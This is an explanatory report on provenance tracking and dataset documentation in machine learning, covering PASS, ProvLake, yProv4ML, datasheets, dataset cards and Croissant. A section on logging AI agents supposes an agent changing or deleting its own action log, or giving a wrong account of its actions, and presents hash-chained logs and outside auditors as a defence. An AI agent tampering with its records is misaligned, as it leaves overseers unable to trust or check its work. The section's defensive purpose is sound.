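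Even with this much detail, PASS cannot follow data inside a program. Researchers at Iowa State University had logs from about 400 experiments on heat in cracked materials, and a Python script that read all the logs before selecting which ones to plot. PASS recorded every log as a source of the plot. A colleague had written extra code that logged the inputs and outputs of the script's functions, which showed which data the script had actually used. This code missed anything done with Python's built-in operators, and it could not detect which version of a library was installed.

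The table applies this to the deduplication step in the gardener's example.

| Where the record is made | What it could contain | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow engine | The step's settings, its place in the sequence, and the datasets that went in and came out | Changes to the saved pages outside the workflow, and which pages matched |
| Operating system | The exact program and libraries, and every file read or written, including in trial runs | Which page replaced which within a file |
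| The program's own log | The match between the gardener's page and the reprint, and the decision to drop the gardener's page | Anything the programmer did not think to log |

The second version of PASS lets the other two send their records down to the operating system, so one query can cover all three. In the Kepler example, PASS's records show that the input changed, and Kepler's show that the result depended on it. Existing programs can be hard to adapt, however. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues found that Firefox handles page visits and writes files in separate parts of its code, and that connecting them would take a lot of re-engineering.

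The second version of PASS added between 1% and 23% to running times. The slowdown had also varied with the original, which made building Linux take 10.5% longer but lengthened a biologist's protein comparison only from 309 seconds to 315. Creating 2,500 tiny files took more than three times as long. Programs that mostly calculate lose little time, while those that constantly write files lose more. Training a model is mostly calculation, so recording its main steps should add fairly little to its running time.

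### Records of computations that no longer run

PASS can turn a file's history into a script that reruns the commands that produced it. The script is useful only while the programs and inputs still exist, and two studies of shared scientific code suggest that they often do not last.

*Why workflows break* (Zhao and colleagues, 2012) tested whether workflows that scientists had written for the Taverna engine and shared on the myExperiment website still ran and gave the same results. As many as 80% failed, mainly because they relied on other people's online services that had changed or disappeared. Others lacked example data or the software they needed. Each workflow still listed all its steps in order, but the steps that used a missing service could not run.

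The second study looked at Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, text and results. Users can run the blocks of code, called cells, in any order. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected more than a million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to run them again. Only 24.1% ran, and only 4% produced the same results as before, according to *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021), a blog post about the study.

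Common causes were missing software, inaccessible data, cells run out of order and hidden state. Hidden state means a result depends on something no longer visible in the notebook. For example, a user might run a cell that sets a threshold to 5 and then delete the cell. The threshold stays in the computer's memory and affects later results, but anyone who opens the notebook later cannot tell that it was set.

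A good provenance log would have helped with some of these failures by listing the missing software and the order of the cells. But it could not restore an online service or the gardener's page as it was on 3 March, so a company that wants to rebuild its March dataset has to keep the pages and programs too.

### An oil and gas project

Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2020), in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, followed data from raw files to trained models in an oil and gas project. The project trained neural networks to recognise geological structures, such as bodies of salt, in seismic images of slices through the ground. Geoscientists, programmers and machine learning specialists worked on different parts of the task with their own tools and databases. In an earlier paper, *Provenance Data in the Machine Learning Lifecycle in Computational Science and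 Engineering* (2019), the team noted that people often tracked such work by hand, which was slow and led to errors.

The ProvLake system collects provenance through logging calls in the programs themselves. A programmer adds one call before each data transformation to send the inputs and settings to ProvLake, and another after it to send the outputs. ProvLake gives every value an identifier, so it can link two programs when one uses the other's output, even if they ran on different machines. It stores the result as a graph in PROV-ML, an extension of PROV with terms for things like training, validation and model settings.

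The record covered three phases of the work:

- **Curating the raw data.** ProvLake recorded the location of each seismic file and the geographic coordinates inside it. It also linked the file to a separate database in which geoscientists had entered the oil field, the geological basin and nearby wells.
- **Preparing the training data.** The record included the range of slices that someone had selected, the size of the image tiles cut from them and the threshold for filtering out noise.
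- **Training.** ProvLake recorded the settings, the error on each batch of examples, the start and end times, the computers used and the location of the finished model.

Souza and colleagues wrote seven queries that people on the project might need, and the record could answer all of them.

| Query | Starting point | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trained model | The coordinates, basin, oil field and number of slices behind its training data |
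| 2 | A trained model | The tile size, noise threshold and range of slices used to prepare that data |
| 3 | A training dataset | The settings and test results of the model with the lowest error |
| 4 | A training dataset | The average, shortest and longest time to process a batch |
| 5 | A range of slices | The average training times and test results of the models trained on it |
| 6 | The dataset in query 5 | The original seismic file, with its basin and oil field |
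| 7 | A range of slices | The resulting models in order of quality, with their settings and results in training and validation |

To answer the first query, the software starts at the model, follows the graph back through training and preparation to the seismic file, and then gets the basin and oil field from the geoscientists' database. None of the three places in the earlier table would normally contain the whole answer, because the geological facts came from people.

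The overhead test ran eight training workflows at once on eight nodes with 48 GPUs in total, part of a cluster with 393 nodes and 946 GPUs. Each workflow produced about 15,000 records. Training took about 21.3 minutes without ProvLake, and the fastest version with ProvLake took 8.6 seconds (0.67%) longer.

This version was fast partly because it collected 50 records before sending them and did not make the training program wait for a reply. A version with a smaller queue took about 7% longer. Saving a backup copy of the records on disk barely changed the running time, so Souza and colleagues suggest it may be worth doing. With one, two, four or eight workflows, the running time stayed between 21.4 and 21.6 minutes. These results are good evidence that logging each batch adds little running time at this scale, but they do not cover all 946 GPUs.

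Souza and colleagues measured the overhead of recording provenance only during training, although they describe data curation as the most complex phase, with much manual work by specialists. Their measurements also leave out the work of setting up the record, since somebody has to describe each workflow in a configuration file and decide where to put the calls that record provenance. If a later question concerns a step without a call, the record will not contain the answer.

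The low overhead also depends on the level of detail recorded. ProvLake records which batch a program processed and what the error was, but it does not trace each model parameter to individual training examples. *ProvQML* (2026) presents a system that links each parameter to the training data behind it at every training step, for models trained with database queries. In one test, recording these links increased training time about fivefold, from 54 to 272.80 seconds.

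### yProv4ML and the size of the record

Adding logging calls is easier if they resemble ones developers already use. *yProv4ML* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents a Python library whose calls are similar to those of MLflow, a common tool for tracking machine learning experiments. A developer marks the start and end of a run and chooses what to log in between, and the output is a PROV file. The library separates fixed settings, such as the learning rate, from values that change during training, such as the error or the power consumption. It also records links to files, including saved copies of the model, and automatically lists the installed software.

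The library has run on more than 500 GPUs in parallel. In one project, researchers used it on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, while comparing models of 100 million to 1.4 billion parameters trained on 23 years of satellite measurements. They wanted to know which combinations of model size, data and processors gave the best results for the energy used.

The measured overhead is in storage. PROV's text format stores long lists of numbers inefficiently, so newer versions of yProv4ML can put them in separate files designed for scientific data. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares the storage sizes for one record.

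| Format | Size | Size after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one PROV text file | 39.82 MB | 8.65 MB |
| Measurements in a separate Zarr file | 2.74 MB | 2.14 MB |
| Measurements in a separate NetCDF file | 2.35 MB | 2.30 MB |

The separate files reduce the total size by more than 90%, although much of that reduction disappears if the original is compressed too. Padovani and colleagues describe the library's overhead as minimal but do not report how much it slows training, so its overhead cannot be compared with ProvLake's.

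Padovani and colleagues' sample code logs the training dataset as a single item, along with the transformation applied to it. A developer could log more, but they leave tracking each example's contribution for future work. The record is also not yet enough to repeat a run automatically. They hope to make this possible by adding the exact version of the code and the commands that started the job.

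### What company-wide logs contain

Google's developers use TensorFlow Extended, a platform that records provenance for every pipeline without anyone adding logging calls. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed the records of 3,000 pipelines over four months. Hundreds of teams had built them for purposes such as advertising and recommending videos. The pipelines had trained more than 450,000 models, and the records described 7.7 million program runs and 20 million inputs and outputs.

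Training took only 20% of the computing time. The rest went to steps such as preparing and checking data and testing models. Pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, and 1.12% of pipelines did so more than 100 times a day. Only about one in four retrained models went into use. The others were no better than the model they would have replaced, failed a check, or were held back to avoid overloading the deployment system.

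Xin and colleagues used the records to train a model to predict whether a run would lead to a deployed model. By skipping runs that were unlikely to do so, Google could avoid up to half of the wasted computing without deploying models less often. This saving gives companies a reason besides regulation to keep provenance records, whereas EML offered researchers no comparable benefit.

The frequent updates also complicate the gardener's question. If a pipeline replaces its model seven times a day, a complaint about "the model" could refer to any of several models trained on overlapping but different data. An investigator would need to know when the gardener saw the pruning advice and which model was in use then. Google's records can link a model to the blocks of data it was trained on, but a block might contain one day's activity by all the users of a video service, so the records would not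 identify a single user's data within it.

Meta's lineage system covers billions of nodes by tracking whole datasets and leaving out finer detail. Such a system could help someone start looking for the pruning text by finding every dataset that came from the March crawl, but it could not show which of those datasets still contained the text.

### When an AI agent is the one being recorded

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running a command or editing a file. In 2026, Darapaneni and colleagues proposed "decision–action lineage", which would extend provenance to what these agents do. If the company asks an agent to clean its crawl, the agent chooses the steps as it goes, so a log of its actions may be the only record of which pages it removed.

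If the agent can write to the folder that contains the log, it can also change or delete the log. It might do this without trying to conceal anything, for example by deleting old logs when someone asks it to free up disk space.

Holland and colleagues designed PASS for users and programs that cooperate willingly, but the second version offers some protection against programs that do not. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues give the example of malicious software that gets in through a web browser. It may be able to falsify the browser's own record, but to hide completely it also has to take control of the operating system. The company could apply the same idea by having the operating system, or a separate machine, record the agent's commands. That record would show that the agent deleted a page but probably not why, and the agent's own explanation might be wrong.

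The company can also use a hash function to make changes to the log detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. A tamper-evident log uses these codes to link each entry to the one before.

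| Entry | What the log contains | How the software calculates the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opened the March crawl | Hash of entry 1 |
| 2 | The agent deleted the gardener's page as a duplicate of the reprint | Hash of code 1 and entry 2 together |
| 3 | The agent saved the remaining pages | Hash of code 2 and entry 3 together |

If someone later changes "deleted" to "kept" in entry 2, the entry no longer matches code 2. The person could calculate a new code 2, but then code 3 would be wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code and leave no sign of the change. The company therefore has to send the latest code regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. A rewritten log will then end in a different code from the auditor's.

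If the log contains only a hash of the gardener's page, the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. To let the auditor check one entry without seeing the rest, the company can hash the entries separately, combine the codes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single code is left for the auditor to keep. For a log of about a million entries, it can prove that one of them belongs to the log by revealing that entry and 20 codes. It should add a random value to each entry before hashing, since otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short entry and check the guess against its code.

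If the codes match, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the entries since the company sent the last code, but not whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the company sends a code every hour, someone can still rewrite up to an hour of entries before the next one. If the agent deletes the log, the auditor can use the code to show that a log existed but not to recover it.

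An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain either, so the auditor needs a record from somewhere else to find it. For example, the gardener's web server may have logged a second visit from the company's crawler, in April, that does not appear in the company's log.

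## Datasheets for datasets: documentation written by hand

A log can record that the company's software deleted the gardener's page on a certain day, but a person has to write down why the company wanted gardening advice and whether anyone thought of asking the people who wrote it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that the makers of every machine learning dataset record such information by answering a common list of questions.

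"Datasheets for Datasets" took its idea from electronics, where even the simplest component, such as a capacitor, comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such custom, and developers often reused datasets without knowing much about the people they covered. In an earlier study, Gebru and a co-author found that three commercial programs for classifying gender were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women.

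The comparison with electronics is limited because international standards specify tests for components, while dataset makers describe their own work in their own words. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains.

### Fifty-one questions

The questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table gives shortened versions of the questions, with invented answers for the company that crawled the gardener's page.

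| Group | Number of questions | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did you make the dataset? | To train a model that writes text |
| Composition | 16 | Is it a representative sample of something larger? | No, the scoring program favours prose that resembles an encyclopedia |
| Collection | 11 | Did the people concerned consent, and can they change their minds? | We did not ask, but they can write to us |
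| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | Did you keep the raw data? | Only until deduplication finished |
| Uses | 5 | Are there tasks it should not be used for? | Advice on pesticides, because many pages are old |
| Distribution | 6 | Will anyone outside the company receive it? | No |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will you delete entries, and how will users find out? | Yes, but we cannot reach teams that already have a copy |

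A log could supply a few of the answers in a datasheet, such as whether the raw data still exists, but not why the dataset was created. Nor would it show that nobody asked for consent, since a request that was never made leaves no entry. Other questions cover what the labellers earned, whether an ethics board reviewed the project, and whether looking at the data might distress someone.

Gebru and colleagues write that making a datasheet "is not intended to be automated". They want dataset makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that thinking about the answers can still change the plan.

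Gebru and colleagues revised the list of questions for about a year, trying it on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them among the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that dataset makers could answer without making a legal judgement.

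### Related documents and earlier research

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar document for language datasets, the data statement. It describes the speakers, the annotators and the variety of language, so that users can judge whether results are likely to hold for other people. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a trained model's intended uses, performance and limits, with some information about its training data. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that datasheets and model cards have each been cited more than 2,000 times. It also reports that recent studies found such documents inconsistent and incomplete, with too few organisational incentives to produce them.

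"Datasheets for Datasets" drew rather little on the research in the earlier sections. In the January 2020 version of the paper, 11 of the 45 references concern provenance or metadata. Two are about databases, including the 2009 survey by Cheney and colleagues, and are cited to support a remark that machine learning researchers rarely discuss provenance. The paper cites the other nine together in one sentence about metadata practices in fields such as geoscience and medicine. They include MIAME and a 2006 geoscience project already called "DataSheets". Neither PROV nor EML appears.

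Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not intended for tracking provenance or versions, so work on lineage was less relevant than experience with metadata. Datasheets, like MIAME, allow free-text answers, and by 2018 biologists had many years of evidence about how that turns out. Gebru and colleagues foresaw some of the same problems. They warn that datasheets take time, may expose a company to legal risk, and will probably be written only where they fit into a team's existing workflow.

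### Datasets as infrastructure

A single datasheet can leave it unclear who made each decision. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes five documents, modelled on those software engineers write, with specific people responsible for them.

| Document | Questions it answers | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Do we need data at all, for whom and for what? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
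| Design document | Would an existing dataset do? What trade-offs are we making? | Design owner, subject expert, reviewer |
| Implementation diary | How did we carry out the design, and what went differently from the plan? | Implementation owner, data creators and labellers |
| Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements, and is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance plan | How will we find and fix errors and outdated data? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

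Hutchinson and colleagues at Google argue that datasets are infrastructure, which people take for granted until it breaks. Researchers compete to get the best score on a shared dataset, so they carefully document the differences between their models and treat the data as fixed. Data work earns little credit, so it is poorly documented, which lowers its standing further. LTER's information managers had much the same problem.

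The order of the documents matters because if the company has to write down its requirements before it crawls anything, it can't later invent a purpose to suit whatever it collected. The diary would be the natural place to note that the deduplication program had kept a reprint and dropped the original. The scheme also includes the gardener, as someone who contests the data.

When a document names an owner, an auditor or a court has somebody to question, which may not be true of a datasheet signed by a whole team. Hutchinson and colleagues call visibility and ownership necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The owners and reviewers in their scheme could all work for the same company. Writing five documents also takes more time than writing one, and Hutchinson and colleagues say the field seldom rewards such work.

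### Lessons from archives

In 2020 Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru suggested that machine learning researchers should learn from archives, which have long collected material about people and have professional codes for doing so. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main lessons. Archivists weigh risks and benefits before deciding whether to collect something, and they record the decision. Many machine learning researchers instead collect as much as they can and present the size of a dataset as an achievement.

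Archivists have since replied that these lessons left out provenance, the principle on which modern archives are based. In archives, provenance means keeping a creator's records together, in their original order, and separate from anyone else's, because a record's meaning depends partly on the records around it. Suppose the gardener's page says to prune in late February, and another page on the site mentions that the garden is in Cornwall. A crawl that keeps only the first page loses the garden's location, which a reader in Norway needs, even if the company can trace the first page to its exact address.

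Archivists have also come to doubt that a record has only one creator. One of their examples is a fur trader's birchbark journal from 1802–03. Its history includes the Indigenous communities who wrote on birchbark before the trader did, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book. By the same reasoning, the creators of the training data include the contract worker who labelled the pruning text and whoever chose the encyclopedia articles for the scoring program.

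The archivists propose training and paying "data archivists" to interpret and describe datasets, because someone has to do the work that a documentation standard requires. This agrees with what happened at LTER. It would be harder for a crawl. The company could group pages by website fairly easily, since the crawler already has their addresses, but no staff of realistic size could describe every site in a collection of billions of pages.

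### What practitioners write when asked

Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), interviewed 14 people on four teams at a large technology company, twice each, in the summer of 2020. Between the interviews, they gave participants a 15-page form with all 51 datasheet questions and a good example, and asked them to describe a dataset they had recently worked with.

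Heger and colleagues analysed 11 completed forms, and only one had consistently detailed answers. One participant wrote only "Yes" when asked whether and how the company would support older versions. Five people answered the question about unsuitable tasks with some version of "no". Participants often left an answer blank when they did not know it, and only one checked an answer with a colleague. Those who worked near the end of a pipeline often could not say how the data had been collected, and trusted that earlier teams had done it properly.

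The interviews help to explain the short answers. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," said one participant, who added that people support documentation more when there is less "friction" in filling it out. Edwards and colleagues had found the same metadata friction among climate scientists. Participants mostly wanted to know whether they were allowed to use a dataset. They connected the questions with possible harm only after being prompted.

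Two of the five researchers had helped write *Datasheets for Datasets*, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. They also point out that their exercise was not a fair test of datasheets, because participants got every question at once, in a separate document, usually long after the decisions the questions covered. Ten of the 14 participants also chose streaming datasets, which grow continuously, though datasheets were not designed for them.

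A good datasheet seems to help its readers. Heger and colleagues describe an experiment by Karen Boyd in which data scientists and engineers thought aloud about a dataset and a proposed use for it. Those who had a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. But Boyd had written the datasheet for the experiment, and the forms from the technology company suggest that most datasheets would be much less detailed.

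Bhardwaj and colleagues examined the documentation for 25 datasets from the datasets track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The track has encouraged authors to use datasheets or similar documents since it began in 2021, according to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025). Six of the 25 datasets had no such document. Among the other 19, some authors had altered the standard template in ways that left out important details, and some gave information that was ambiguous or impossible to check.

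They also graded the datasets on 19 points drawn from data curation, the profession of looking after research data for later use. The graders disagreed on 32% of ratings in a training round and on 7% in the last, after three rounds of clearer instructions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice and from discussions in which graders changed their ratings.

Some disagreements arose mostly because people understood the same term differently, not because they were careless. To an engineer, a "reliable" dataset is accurate and consistently available, while to a curator it is one that can stand for the facts it records. Three graders read the same statement about one dataset's possible harms, and one rated it fully adequate, one partly adequate and one inadequate. If a regulator requires an "adequate" description of ethical issues without defining "adequate", inspectors will probably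 disagree in the same way.

### What dataset pages contain

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, as of March 2023. The site suggests a five-section template called a dataset card. Only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with anything in it, but those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

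Among datasets with cards, 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded had some content in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, or popular datasets may come from teams with more time to write, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

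*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) turns the datasheet questions into a yes-or-no test and applies it to 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites.

| Information on the dataset's page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used it for | 95% |
| Number of entries | 90% |
| Licence or terms of use | 79% |
| How the makers collected the data | 53% |
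| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| Whether people consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| List of known errors | 0% |

The test covered only the download page, so a separate paper might have supplied some of the missing facts. It also checked whether information was present, not whether it was true. Still, the pattern is close to what Heger and colleagues found, in that dataset makers explain how to use the data but say much less about how they got it.

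The site made a large difference. All 25 datasets from one site and 92% from another linked to papers or systems that had used the data, because those sites had a place for the links. No dataset had such links on the two sites without a place for them. Conferences may have a similar influence. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) found that 58% of 232 dataset papers at NeurIPS discussed social concerns, compared with 12% of papers in journals that publish descriptions of scientific data. The NeurIPS track encourages authors to attach documentation, but its datasets may also raise more social concerns than, say, soil measurements.

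Formal documentation requirements are growing. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that by 2025, 426 of the 497 papers in the NeurIPS track came with a machine-readable description in the Croissant format. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses a documentation standard's proposed "zero draft" from September 2025, which includes a template for datasets.

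### Cards drafted by language models

If people won't write documentation, a language model could draft it from what they have already written. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tried this for 48 Hugging Face models in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They gave a language model the files in each model's repository and any associated paper. Of the 48 cards it generated, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the rest had a median of one inaccurate section. Typical errors were speculation and citations that did not match the text. The models were popular and already had long cards, so results for obscure models would probably be worse.

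Dataset cards are harder for language models to draft than model cards. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models draft both kinds of card from research papers and compared the drafts with 2,541 reference cards. The best model rarely made things up, but it filled in only 70% of the fields in the reference dataset cards, against 79% for model cards. All ten models scored worse on quality for dataset cards, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to papers that treat data as a side issue. Coverage was poorest for subjects such as ethics and maintenance. Other language models had written the reference cards, though human experts checked a sample and rated them well above unedited drafts.

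In *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), people checked the drafts more thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in 30 fields for each of 102 dataset papers, and 22 annotators compared the entries with the papers, with at least three ratings for each entry. They judged the entry fully correct in 83.4% of ratings. Of the ratings where they found a problem, 43.0% were for incomplete entries, 19.5% for information in the wrong field, and only 9.7% for invented information, which is about 1.6% of all ratings.

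Arda and colleagues then used the corrected entries to test other systems. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1. The scoring gives partial credit on some fields and requires an exact match on others, so this doesn't mean the system was right 71% of the time. When a paper contained the information for a field about responsible use, the system left that field blank only 2.4% of the time. More often, the information was missing from the papers themselves, which lacked it for 35.6% of the responsible-use fields.

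Newer models will probably make fewer reading mistakes, but they still can't determine whether labellers were paid fairly if nobody recorded their pay. Arda and colleagues instructed the models to leave a field empty when the information was missing. A plausible guess about consent is worse than a blank, so a company that uses a model to draft its datasheets would be wise to give the same instruction.

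### Stale answers, self-interest and reflection

Handwritten documentation goes out of date, and its authors have an interest in what it says. Heger and colleagues' participants raised the first problem. One said that a datasheet written two years earlier would not inspire much confidence, and others trusted only the code. None of the 100 datasets that Rondina and colleagues tested had a list of errors or explained what would happen to old versions. Gebru and colleagues recommend a new datasheet for each new version, but they admit that rapidly changing data would need a different approach. Rewriting 51 answers by hand for each update would be impractical for the Google pipelines that update their models seven times a day.

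The evidence of self-interest is less direct. Product teams avoided legal and ethical questions when they could, and hardly any dataset pages mention uses to avoid. Some of this is surely due to ignorance or lack of time. A participant asked about future harms reasonably replied that one "cannot predict the future". But some of it may be concealment, and a reader of the datasheet cannot tell which explanation applies.

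Defenders of datasheets usually reply that writing one is worthwhile even if few people read it, because the questions make dataset makers think. Heger and colleagues found some support for this. One participant called the exercise "thought provoking" and began applying the questions to other datasets, and another liked the idea of colleagues considering them even without knowing the answers. But these are only a few remarks, and most participants wrote very short answers. They were also describing existing data, so the study could not test the main claim, that reading the questions before collecting data changes how people collect it.

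Automation would weaken the case for reflection, since a person who approves a model's draft may think no harder than one who writes "Yes". Participants still wanted as much automation as possible. The two aims conflict less if software and people answer different questions. Software can update the page count, dates and filter settings, which go stale fastest, whenever the dataset changes. People can explain why they chose a minimum length in March, and that explanation stays true of the March dataset even if they change the filter in June.

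Dividing the work this way would not make a reluctant company candid, so someone outside the company still has to check the datasheet against the pages.

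## Croissant: dataset descriptions that software can read

In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released Croissant, a format that puts facts about a dataset, such as its licence, in labelled fields. Ordinary software can read the fields, check some of them and use them to load the data. Someone comparing the licences of a thousand datasets described in Croissant can therefore use such software instead of reading every datasheet, or having a language model read them and accepting some mistakes.

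### FAIR, schema.org and linked data

Croissant draws on earlier work in science and web search. In 2016 Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) applies them to machine learning datasets. To be findable, a dataset needs detailed metadata and a permanent identifier. Accessible data need not be open to everyone; a hospital, for example, may reasonably ask users to prove who they are. Interoperable data works with data from other sources, and reusable data needs a clear licence and a known origin. The principles do not prescribe a file format, so each repository still had to decide how to record this information.

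Much of Croissant's vocabulary comes from schema.org, which Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex developed for labelling information on web pages. The owner of a page adds a block of labelled text that search engines can read but visitors don't see. For a dataset, the labels include name, creator, licence and download address.

Schema.org is also a form of linked data, which gives every thing and every label its own web address as an identifier. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira, 2026) lists four principles: use these identifiers as names, make them addresses that people can look up, provide useful information there in a standard form, and link to other addresses. If two records use the same address for "creator", a program can match the fields without guessing from the English word.

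The designers of schema.org and of DCAT, a similar vocabulary for data catalogues, wanted to help people find data. Google Research's *Croissant* points out that machine learning developers also need to combine images with tables and to separate training examples from test examples. A schema.org record can lead a developer to the right files, but the developer still has to write code to open them.

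### What a record contains

*Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides the format into four layers. Its example is PASS, a large collection of photographs without people. The photographs are in archive files, and a separate table gives details such as where each one was taken.

| Layer | In the PASS record | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | Name, description, citation, web page and Creative Commons licence | Include PASS in a search for datasets with that licence |
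| Files | Address, format and checksum of the table and an archive, and a rule that the images are the archive's .jpg files | Download the files and check that they are the right ones |
| Record structure | Each record combines an image with the table row that has the same code | Match each photograph to its details |
| Machine learning semantics | Two of the table's columns are a latitude and a longitude | Treat the two numbers as one place |

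To load PASS, a program downloads the archive and checks its hash against the checksum. It unpacks the .jpg files, removes ".jpg" from each name to get a code, and finds the table row with that code. It then returns the photograph and its details as one record. A researcher needs only a few lines of code to do this, and almost the same lines work for other Croissant datasets. A good datasheet could contain the same facts, but the researcher would have to write a loading program from them.

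The fourth layer can also mark which field is a label and which examples are for training, validation or testing. COCO, a set of labelled photographs, has separate archives for these purposes, so a program that needs only the validation images can skip the others.

These checks depend on correct entries. In the sample PASS record in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), the checksums are labelled SHA-256 but have 32 characters instead of 64. A program that compared them with the real files would report a mismatch even if the files were intact.

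Croissant handles data that keeps growing better than datasheets do. The specification's example is a set of share prices with one file per year. The maintainer marks the dataset as live and adds a checksum for every file except the current year's. Users can then verify the old files and know that the newest will change.

Akhtar and colleagues report that people who tried the format found its records readable and complete. However, all nine volunteers came from Croissant's own development community, so the test provides little evidence of how other dataset makers would manage.

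### Provenance and permissions

A Croissant extension for responsible AI adds fields for many datasheet topics, such as how people collected and labelled the data, what biases it may have and which uses suit it. Most of these fields hold free text, so software can check little more than whether they are filled in.

Croissant 1.1, from January 2026, reuses PROV instead of adding a new provenance vocabulary. MLCommons recommends PROV-O, PROV's linked-data form, and shows how to attach it at several levels of granularity.

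- **A whole dataset.** ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately distorted photographs, *wasDerivedFrom* ImageNet.
- **A file.** A file of raw data *wasGeneratedBy* a web crawl in October 2023 and *wasAttributedTo* the Common Crawl Foundation.
- **A column.** A column of labels *wasAttributedTo* a labelling program.
- **A single value.** Each label *wasAttributedTo* the person who wrote it, with that person's age and gender taken from the same table.

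The company that crawled the gardener's page could use the last method to give every training text the address of its source. A program could then list all the texts from a given site. The gardener's page, which deduplication removed, would need an entry in a second set of records, linked to its replacement. Croissant can represent this, since one set of records can refer to another, but the company does not have to include the second set. PROV is also only a recommendation, and the specification leaves the interpretation of outside vocabularies to whoever uses the file, so a program can load the whole dataset and ignore its provenance.

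For usage rights, MLCommons recommends two more existing vocabularies. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), common in health research, has codes for permissions such as "general research use". The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard, can attach conditions to a permission. A Croissant file cannot prevent anyone from copying the data, so a restriction has an effect only if the user's software reads and follows the policy. MLCommons (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes Croissant with these additions as an "active enforcer" of data governance.

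The policy may also differ from what its author meant. In one of the specification's examples, the text permits general research as long as it is non-commercial, but the record below it contains the code for health, medical or biomedical use. Software that followed the record would deny access to a university linguist whom the text would allow to use the data.

### The NeurIPS requirement

Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 papers from the NeurIPS datasets track from 2021 to 2023, before the track required Croissant, and found that 57% drew on data that already existed. Authors often wrote that they had "collected" or "exported" this data, without making clear whether they had downloaded a finished file or scraped a website and cleaned up the result. Provenance was clearer when researchers had gathered the data themselves, but information about the people involved could still be missing. Of 41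 papers that used crowd workers, 13 did not name the platform that supplied them, so a reader could not look into the working conditions.

The datasets were also scattered across hosting sites. Forty-four papers used personal or laboratory websites and 32 used Google Drive, which had no place for structured metadata or version history. Only 20 used Hugging Face and eight used Kaggle. Authors put licences in the main text, in an appendix or on the hosting site. Wu and colleagues report in their text that they found no licence for 36 papers, but their table lists 30.

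In 2025 NeurIPS began to require that datasets have a lasting public host and a Croissant file. It reports that more than 80% of accepted papers used Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML, all of which generate Croissant files automatically. Among initial submissions, 11.9% had no licence in the file, 4.9% had no description, 3.5% had no web address and under 1% had no name. Few submissions used Croissant's responsible-AI extension.

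The share without a licence is close to the 13–15% in the earlier review. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues searched published papers and hosting sites, while NeurIPS counted gaps in the files that authors first submitted. Still, they give little reason to think that the rule made many more authors choose a licence. The clearer benefit of the rule is that people now know where to look for a dataset's licence.

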